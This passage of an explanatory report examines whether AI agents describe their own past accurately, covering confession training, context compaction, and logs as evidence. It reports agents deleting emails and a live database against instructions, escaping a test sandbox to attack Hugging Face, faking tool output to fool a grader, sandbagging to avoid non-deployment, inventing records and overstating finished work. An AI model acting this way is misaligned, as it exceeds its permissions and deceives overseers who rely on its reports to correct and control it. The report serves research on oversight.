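OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more honest through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output after its answer, which the company calls a confession. A system message requests the confession, and the model then lists three things:

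1. the instructions and goals that its answer should have met
2. whether the answer met each one, with reasons
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model can admit that it broke a rule without losing reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed this requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

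OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model disobeyed and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. The wording suggests a share of all cases, not of violations, which makes a large difference:

| Share of cases with a violation (invented) | Violations left unconfessed if the total is 4.4% of cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
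| 10% | 44% |

The result is still encouraging because these tasks were meant to produce many violations. But a user can't conclude from it that the model admits more than 95 percent of its mistakes.

### Why honesty might be easier to train

A model could learn to fool the confession judge as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will often be the easier way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might also have a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

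OpenAI tested this with the word-count task, using a weak judge for both outputs. During training, the model learned to trick the judge with its labelled sentences, and the judge became less accurate at detecting violations. Meanwhile, confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100 percent of its violations. A wrong word count is unusually easy to demonstrate, so the result may not carry over to a disputed design choice in a long coding session.

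Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say clearly that the behaviour had made it fail an objective. Training had little effect when the model had behaved well, since even the untrained model rarely confessed to anything false.

One test had the opposite result. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

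A comparison with reasoning text supports the same conclusion. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the reasoning, the confession or both. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. The researchers consider these tests a poor match for confessions, because being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily wrongdoing.

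### Limits of confessions

According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from confusion, as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. Rewards for honesty can't correct an error the model doesn't know about. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer people's questions honestly but not confess to problems nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with limited data and computation.

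The training also changes the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns could in theory reduce task performance. The paper instead trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does the task. Other honesty training doesn't use a separate confession. Anthropic reports that its best methods included prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception.

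A model can also admit to things it has no tendency to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models 40 questions about each of four traits that their developers had not trained them to have, including making up citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed in 31 of 160 answers (19 percent), while one Qwen model did so once and another four times. None of these models had OpenAI's confession training, but the difference between them shows that admissions need checking too.

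Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession in the original session can draw on its activations from the original answer as well as on the text. This may improve the confession, but they don't know by how much, and they suggest comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. After compaction, a model would lose those activations along with the text.

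Compaction could also leave gaps in the first part of a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed. If the summary left out an instruction, such as "ask before deleting" in the invoice session, the list would be missing it too.

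## Reported cases of systems misdescribing their own history

Reported cases are weaker evidence than experiments, in which researchers decide what record a model receives and know the right answer in advance. In ordinary use, nobody controls the record, and the people who report an incident often have only part of the evidence. But reported cases also cover what users and other agents do once they believe a wrong account, which experiments usually leave out.

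### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), connected the agent OpenClaw to her main email account. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

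Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on X (reproduced in Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records her statement that the agent lost the instruction when OpenClaw compacted its context. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, an aggregator's summary of the coverage, adds that she thought the size of the inbox had triggered the compaction. This would also explain the weeks of good results, because a small test inbox may never have filled the context window. The instruction would then have stayed in the context word for word, and the test could not have revealed a fault that appears only after compaction.

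According to Particle.news, screenshots show the agent later acknowledging that it had violated her instructions and apologizing. The apology does not show whether the agent had remembered the instruction all along, because it would read much the same either way. The summary may have kept the instruction and the agent deleted the emails anyway, which would conflict with Yue's explanation. But the agent could also have learned of the instruction again, either from a saved transcript or from the user's complaint, since users who complain about a broken instruction usually repeat it.

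The admission therefore confirms that Yue gave an instruction and the agent acted against it, which she already knew, but it is not evidence of the cause. If she is right about compaction, the apology is slightly misleading, because "I violated your instruction" suggests that the agent had the instruction at the time. Testing her explanation would require checking whether the instruction was still in the summary the agent was working from. Wang and colleagues chose a summarization prompt to match this incident, and their inbox experiment shows that compaction can lead to unapproved deletions, but not that it did so here.

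### A completion check that Codex may have lost

In April 2026, a Codex user filed a bug report about a similar loss. The report is unverified. It concerns a feature that keeps the agent working towards a goal the user has set. The feature's prompt requires the agent to "perform a completion audit against the actual current state" before it marks the goal as complete. According to the user, compaction often dropped this requirement, with the following result:

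1. The agent is busy with a small part of the work, such as running tests on its latest change.
2. Compaction replaces the session with a message that describes this part as nearly finished.
3. The agent runs the tests and looks at a few of the files it modified.
4. It marks the whole goal as complete.

"Complete" would then be accurate for the small task in the summary but false for the goal the user set. If the diagnosis is right, the record was missing information, and the agent reported reasonably on what it had.

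The user said they had reverse-engineered the compaction message, which is normally unreadable, and found that it didn't properly convey the audit requirement. They had also patched their own copy of Codex to reattach the goal prompt after compaction, which added 462 tokens plus the goal itself, and said that the agent then stopped early much less often. The patch is better evidence because it changes the suspected cause. But the user gave no counts, and someone who has just written a fix may be inclined to see an improvement.

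Two other users described related problems, also unverified. One said that Codex reported a long task as 97 percent finished before compaction and 42 percent finished after it. The user took the drop as a sign of lost memory, but neither figure was independently checked, so the 97 percent could have been the mistake. The other user had told Codex to wait for approval after each stage of a task. After a compaction, Codex apparently applied a real exchange about the previous stage's approval to the current stage and continued, although the user had sent nothing.

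### A meeting that never took place

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the agent, which staff called Claudius, had tools for keeping notes on such things as current balances and projected cash flow, because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window.

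On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

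Its notes then described a meeting with that team. According to the notes, security told Claudius that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

The evidence against the note is unusually good because Anthropic, which ran the experiment and was supposedly the other party at the meeting, states that no meeting occurred. Claudius invented the meeting and falsely attributed the explanation to the security team. The case is also odd because the false record helped by giving Claudius a reason to stop claiming to be human, which the employees' correct objections had not done.

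Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was communicating by email, but it was using Slack. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was an April Fool's joke, though some readers have suggested that the date prompted the model to play one. A joke could explain how the episode ended, but Claudius had already mentioned Sarah the previous afternoon.

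In the same experiment, an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in this version, but a model trained to be helpful may also give in to customers who ask for discounts, whatever its notes contain.

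### An item from another game

Google described a different kind of false record in its account of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue in 2025. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the scaffold, which replaced the action history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a list of goals, which stayed in its context.

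In this game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for severe cases of this problem, in which false information about the state of the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to remove. Each summary is an account of Gemini's own history that it will read later, even though nobody was asking about its past. Gemini's information about the Tea came from training, but once an entry such as "find the Tea" is in the goals, it looks like something the model learned while playing. Correcting the summary alone would leave that goal in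 place.

Every 25 turns, the scaffold had a second instance of Gemini review the gameplay and try to point out hallucinations. This instance received the same context as the first, including its false entries. A reviewer that reads only the summary cannot detect an error that the summary states consistently. Google reports that fixations on false beliefs were not uncommon, and it names the second instance as one of their causes.

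The map was more reliable than the model's own account. The scaffold read each tile's type from the game's memory, stored the tile once the player had explored it, and counted the visits. The model could therefore use the map to check whether it had been somewhere, but not to find out what the guard wanted.

For a second run, the developers told Gemini to act as a new player and disregard what it knew about the game. Google says this seems to have prevented some of the errors but may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

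### A contact list with 93 names

Four agents in the AI Village shared a fabrication. The Village is a project in which models from several companies work towards a goal using their own computers, memory files and a group chat. In May and June 2025, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest, the research group that runs the Village, gives a first-hand account in its *Season 2 Recap*.

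An earlier version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code without having a tool for it. In another case, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, so it made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after a story titled "RESONANCE". o3, Sonnet and two other agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, although several people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

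The search produced files that looked like evidence. An agent that found the empty file could take it as a sign that someone had lost its contents. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and collected the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues. Anyone who found one of these files later would have had a contact list with real addresses that seemed to confirm the original claim.

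A timeline of the same project, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 gave SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, so nobody can compute one for a missing file. This detail may be wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline and the site warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The staff messages it quotes are better evidence. In one, a staff member responded to the agents' closely related belief that their signup form had received responses that were later lost. He told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

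AI Digest gives the same explanation for o3's inventions in general. The other agents tended to accept what o3 told them and wrote it to memory as fact. In this case, o3 invented the contact list, and the other three agents recorded it without noting that the claim came from o3. A note saying "o3 says there is a list of 93 contacts" would have been true and would have shown an agent whose claim to check.

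### Corrections and claims that changed in memory

Christine Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer over a longer period. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how memory works in the Village. An agent takes up to 40 actions, then decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

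She describes a search for another invented document, or perhaps a different account of a similar episode, in which the agents treated the human correction as an attempt to deceive them. The agents cited their logs of looking for the document and discussing whether it was real as support, but these proved only that they had searched. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history for the Village that presented the episode as agents choosing to trust their shared experience over official statements, so agents who read it would conclude that the humans had been wrong.

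In another case, agents playing a game with secret saboteurs among them voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. A Village administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded in its memory that the agent voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The agent that wrote the entry had the correct information at the time, so compaction can't explain the error.

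A claim can also become exaggerated as agents copy it. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to nonprofit organizations. The charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated. The agents recorded it as proof of interest, to include in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were citing figures that had no source, telling other organizations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and that it cut screening time by 90 percent.

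Text from outside sources, such as web pages, emails or other users' messages, can also enter an agent's stored memory and later look like something the agent itself established.

### Whether a database could be restored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit's platform, where an agent builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change live systems. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data.

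When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, the agent denied that the feature existed and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin recovered the data anyway, so at least one version had survived.

Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, described a rollback as reversing edits by the user or the agent along with "any database changes and AI conversation context". But according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. It may have known from training that deleting a live database is often permanent and answered on that basis. To be accurate, it should have replied that it had deleted the data and did not know whether Replit kept copies.

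Only the claim about all versions concerns the agent's own history. A transcript of its commands could show that it deleted the database, but not what backups existed elsewhere. The agent made a claim about what it had done without knowing enough about the platform to support it. SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

According to the documentation, a rollback also reverses the conversation with the agent. If Lemkin had rolled back and then asked the agent about the deletion, the agent might have found no record of it in the conversation and denied that anything had happened.

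Lemkin also asked why the agent had deleted the data. Tom's Hardware quotes its explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". According to Fortune, it mentioned panicking in response to empty queries. A log could be checked for empty results just before the deletion, but nobody has offered evidence of panic beyond the agent's own statement, which is what a human programmer might say after such a mistake. SaaStr's account nevertheless repeats the claim of panic, in quotation marks, as part of the sequence of events.

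The questioning may have affected the answers. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. Asking for an apology presupposes that the agent was at fault and ought to feel sorry, and a cooperative agent will give an account that fits those assumptions.

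Replit announced changes within days. It began separating development databases from live ones and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation. The documentation should help the agent answer questions about whether data can be restored, but it gives the agent no new evidence about why it acts as it does.

### Should people ask a chatbot about its mistakes?

Advice against asking chatbots to explain themselves is older than these incidents. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, written when ChatGPT could not search the web, describes a chatbot that rated fantasy characters as chess players and then explained the ratings. The explanations were designed to sound plausible and had no connection to how the chatbot had produced the ratings.

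The essay argues that the system cannot determine how it reached an earlier answer, so its explanation must be new text based only on the earlier conversation. It adds that the system favours text that will please the user over accurate text, and concludes that asking a chatbot to explain itself will "guarantee a lie".

A model's after-the-fact explanation can happen to be right, and in tests of reasoning models, what they wrote before answering sometimes mentioned the hint they had used. But a model can misstate the cause of its output even when nothing is missing from its record. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added by the school method when it had computed the sum another way. Lemkin's question about why the agent deleted the database was also about a cause.

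The argument is weaker for questions about events. The essay acknowledges that the system has a limited memory of previous questions and answers, and an agent with logs has more information. If Lemkin had asked which commands the agent ran in the last hour, it could have looked them up in its log, and he could have checked its reply there.

The Village's agents have action logs, which allow a partial test. Kozobarich reports that within a session, agents often notice when something doesn't match what they think they did, and check the logs. This is an exception to the argument, but it depends on noticing a mismatch, which is hard once repeated summaries have left only a conclusion such as "I verified before reporting". Village agents can now search the project's whole history, but Kozobarich reports that they seldom use it well.

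In the game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a public progress update that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed immediately, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Even after Claude Opus 4.6 showed the timestamped logs, Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some of the other agents could not find the message. By the end of the day, Opus 4.5 had apologized for spreading unverified information, although its claim was correct.

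This is weaker evidence of a memory error than it seems, because the rules gave a saboteur a reason to deceive the others and Sonnet may have been playing the game. An observer who sees only the messages can't tell whether Sonnet was lying or confidently mistaken. The other agents' reaction is more informative. Most of them had no reason to protect Sonnet, yet they gave up a correct belief that the log supported because one participant kept denying it.

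So the advice applies to agents with logs when they explain why they did something or answer from memory without opening the log, but not when they look up what happened and quote the entry.

The wording of the question matters in both cases. A user who asks "Why did you ignore my instruction?" assumes that the agent had the instruction, and an agent that apologizes accepts that assumption. If Yue had instead asked "What instructions do you currently have about deleting emails?" before the agent resumed work on her inbox, the answer might have revealed that the instruction had been lost while the emails were still there.

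### Frequency and cause

None of these reports can show how often systems misdescribe their past. People publish incidents that are damaging or funny, and hardly anyone reports that an agent correctly listed the files it changed. Project Vend ran for about a month, and Anthropic describes one episode in which the agent claimed to be a person. The Village has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day, and Kozobarich selected a handful of incidents from more than a year of its operation. She notes that the Village isn't a controlled experiment. The models in the 2025 cases are also several generations old, although the Village incidents with Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models are more recent.

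The cause is often uncertain as well. Yue and the Codex user both blamed compaction, which is plausible, but an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. Anthropic could not explain what happened with Claudius, even with full access to its notes and messages.

The reports differ in how well they establish the events. Anthropic, AI Digest and Google described projects for which they had extensive records. Yue and Lemkin described what they saw on their own screens, and Masad confirmed the most important part of Lemkin's account. The Codex reports have no such confirmation. A single case is enough to prove that a fault can occur, and the better-documented cases show that agents can act for days on a record that one of them made up.

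| Case | Record the system had | What it reported | What other evidence showed | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Probably a summary without the instruction, according to Yue | That it had violated her instructions | She had told it to wait; it deleted more than 200 emails | Omission from the record, if Yue is right |
| Codex, April 2026 (unverified) | A compacted session, possibly without the completion check | That the goal was complete | The user found unfinished work | Omission from the record |
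| Project Vend, 2025 | Its own notes | That security staff had explained its behaviour at a meeting | Anthropic says there was no meeting | Invention, with a false source |
| Gemini playing Pokémon, 2025 | Repeated summaries and a list of goals | That it needed the Tea | The item doesn't exist in that game | Invention, drawn from training |
| AI Village contact list, 2025 | Memory files containing o3's claim | That a list of 93 people existed and had gone missing | AI Digest says o3 invented it | Invention, then wrong provenance |
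| AI Village and Heifer International | Notes on a rejection email | That the charity was using their tool | The charity had declined | Alteration, then invention |
| Replit, July 2025 | The session, without documentation on backups | That it had destroyed every version of the database | Lemkin recovered the data | Invention |
| AI Village saboteur game | The public chat and its logs | That it had not revealed its role | The logs contained the message | Omission and wrong provenance, possibly deliberate |

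## What logs can establish that the system cannot

Software writes a log entry when an event occurs, so the entry doesn't depend on how a user later words a question or on what a summary kept. But logs have gaps, and an agent with enough access can sometimes change them, so it matters who keeps a log and what it covers.

### Where an agent's work leaves a record

| Record | Who holds it | Can the model read it? | Could the agent alter it? |
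|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's request log | The company that runs the model | Only if someone supplies a copy | Not normally |
| The scaffold's session transcript | The user, or the company that runs the scaffold | The part in its context window, and the rest if it has a tool for opening or searching the file | Yes, if it can write to the place where the scaffold saves the file |
| Records in the systems the agent acts on | Whoever runs the mail server, code repository or database | If its account has access | Sometimes; an administrator account can often delete or rewrite entries |

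If a provider stores full requests, its log is the best evidence of what information the model had. After compaction, the log contains the summary the model received, so Summer Yue's explanation for her deleted emails could be checked against such a log. But not all providers keep this text, and those that do may delete it after a few weeks.

The session transcript is the best evidence of what the agent did, because it lists the tool calls in order with their results. On a personal computer, the transcript is often an ordinary file, so an agent that can edit the user's files may be able to edit its own transcript.

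A mail server or version history is useful because it doesn't depend on the scaffold. If the mail server has no record of an outgoing message, the agent's claim that it sent one is probably false. These records are weaker evidence of who acted. Git, the most widely used version-history software, takes the author's name from settings on the computer. In the invoice session, if the agent worked under the user's account, Git would record its edit to report.py and her edit to config.py under the same name.

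### Checking a report claim by claim

A user can check an agent's report against these records in four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that could each be true or false independently.
2. For each claim, write down what event a log should contain if the claim is true.
3. Find the record that would have captured that event, and make sure it covers the right period.
4. Mark the claim "supported" if the event is there, "contradicted" if the record is incompatible with the claim, and "unsupported" if the record doesn't settle the matter.

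An event's absence from a log contradicts a claim only if the log would have recorded the event. A complete transcript with no push command contradicts "I pushed the code", but a transcript that breaks off halfway doesn't.

Suppose the invoice session continued after compaction. The agent deleted four old log files, reworded an error message in report.py and pushed the code to the company's shared repository. It then wrote a report with ten claims.

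| Claim in the report | What the records contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| I added a check at line 31 of report.py | The edit and its confirmation | Supported |
| I kept the send call at line 31 | The call, still in the pushed file | Supported |
| I kept it because other scripts use it | Reasoning text with a different reason: the line also handles retries | Unsupported |
| I raised the time limit in config.py | No such edit by the agent, and a message from the user saying she did it | Contradicted |
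| All 12 tests pass | A run with 12 passes, followed by another edit and no further run | Unsupported |
| No test failed along the way | An earlier run in which the retry test timed out | Contradicted |
| I deleted four old log files | Four delete commands, each with a confirmation | Supported |
| You approved the deletion | Her instruction to ask first, and no later approval in a complete transcript | Contradicted |
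| I pushed the changes to the shared repository | The push command, and the new version on the server | Supported |
| Customers now receive each invoice once | No invoices on the mail server since the fix | Unsupported |

Four claims are supported, three are contradicted and three are unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, the tests probably pass, since the agent changed only an error message after the last run, and the user can check by running them again.

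The claim about the tests is typical. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes how a report can cite a real action but claim a broader outcome than that action established. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for common faults in code, and filtered the output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms." This line shows that the linter ran but not what it found. The paper recommends that agents' progress records store each established outcome with its evidence and list pending checks separately.

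The provider's log could also show where the false claims came from. If it contained the summary from the invoice session, the user would see the line about config.py, which names no author, and the plan to clear out the log files. That would point to a faulty record as the likely source of at least two of the false claims.

Checking a report's claims can't reveal what the report leaves out, so the user also has to look through the log for important events and see whether the report mentions them. In this example, she would find the late edit to the error message, which is in none of the ten claims.

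### How often reports and logs disagree

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand against session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only read files and searched the test code, without running a test. Another said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push and ended with commands that list changes. Some reports gave exact numbers, such as "modified 39 files", where the log showed only a handful of edits.

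*AgentSWE*, the source of the nine unsupported final reports described earlier, also tested agents after a coding agent had modified them. The researchers compared what each modified agent said about its work with logs of its actions, the state of the system and the files it produced. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent (39 percent), at least one statement contradicted this evidence. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 23 to 58 percent.

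This doesn't mean that 39 percent of the statements were false, because one contradiction was enough to count the whole run. If each claim has a probability p of being contradicted, independently of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction among n claims is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten claims independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. An agent whose individual statements are right 95 percent of the time could therefore produce a figure much like the one in *AgentSWE*.

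*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a share of misalignment episodes, which uses yet another unit. None of these studies supports a general claim such as "agents misreport their work a third of the time".

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

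Two reports from 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators, reconstruct what happened. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

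OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face by comparing the two companies' separate records, so the finding didn't depend on the agents' own reports. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

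Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the original reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, the investigators could check each against the other.

They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. OpenAI repeated this test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25 percent of them to an agent in the set. It then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators traced a new sample:

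coverage ≈ messages matched to an exact action / messages sampled = 93/100

With a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 86 and 97 percent. Without this test, the investigators might have treated the original selection as a complete account.

Two of the other messages, both from the same agent, came from periods that a reset had erased. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript, but left its posts on the board. The board was therefore the only record of what this agent had done in those periods. When the agent later came across the two messages, it wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

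The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time t1 and, n steps later, the time t2, then step k gets the estimate

t = t1 + (k/n)(t2 − t1)

If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:30 sixty steps later, interpolating by step count puts the twentieth step at 14:10. In a test that hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the method is in stretches of a transcript where an agent rarely saw a clock.

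### How the investigators used agents' own statements

Wijk and colleagues used agents' reasoning text to explain why the agents acted, and other records to establish what they did. The reasoning text sometimes conflicted with the other records. For example, the agent that started the main message board apparently believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own first message had inspired them.

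A log can also accurately preserve a false statement. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as "isolated diagnostics". The version history records this description, but the description is false. Someone who read only the descriptions would be relying on the agent's self-report without realizing it.

Names on the board were also unreliable, since any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. The investigators were unsure at first whether a name always referred to the same agent, but became more confident once they could trace messages to transcripts.

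### Transcripts that agents altered

Agents in the evaluation wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated, so many looked for ways to change the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had faked part of a tool's output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

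OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Wijk and colleagues, who found the false output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them and expected a grader to use similar ones. Both accounts could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

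Many agents also edited log files inside their own test environments. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded those. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in these transcripts. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent cannot access the software that writes it. Even then, the log may contain false output if the agent can interfere with the tool that produces that output.

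### What logs leave open

Logs provide the weakest evidence about intent. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to find the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

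| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 | About 30 |

Most of the agents expressed both motives, so choosing the main one is partly a matter of judgement, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. This was also an unusually favourable case, because they could read the original reasoning. A user whose provider hides or encrypts that text has even less evidence. As the experiments with hints showed, a model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer.

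Logs of an incident also can't show how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The logs can also be too long for people to read in full. Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens. If the average were only 2 million, one person would need about 65 years of full-time reading to get through 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. This model had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It also made ordinary mistakes, as when one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another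 invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A model's account of a log can be as wrong as its account of its own work, so people still have to check the important claims against the original entries.

Some events also happen outside the logged system. The agents passed files to one another through outside services, which the copy of the message board didn't cover. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the compromised service that hosted an earlier board, which erased its messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the dates they were to examine. In the invoice example, the user could have approved the deletion in a phone call with a colleague, and the agent's transcript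 would contain no record of it.

A log also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signals. On 27 June, for example, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

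### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Companies that develop the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Companies that develop the system | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |
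| 26 | Organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

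Most chat assistants and coding agents are not high-risk in themselves, so these articles would not require anyone to keep a log of the invoice session. Article 12 covers events relevant to risks and to monitoring the system, but it doesn't specifically mention reasoning text, so a company could comply and still be unable to show what its system wrote before it made a decision.

### The order to keep deleted chats

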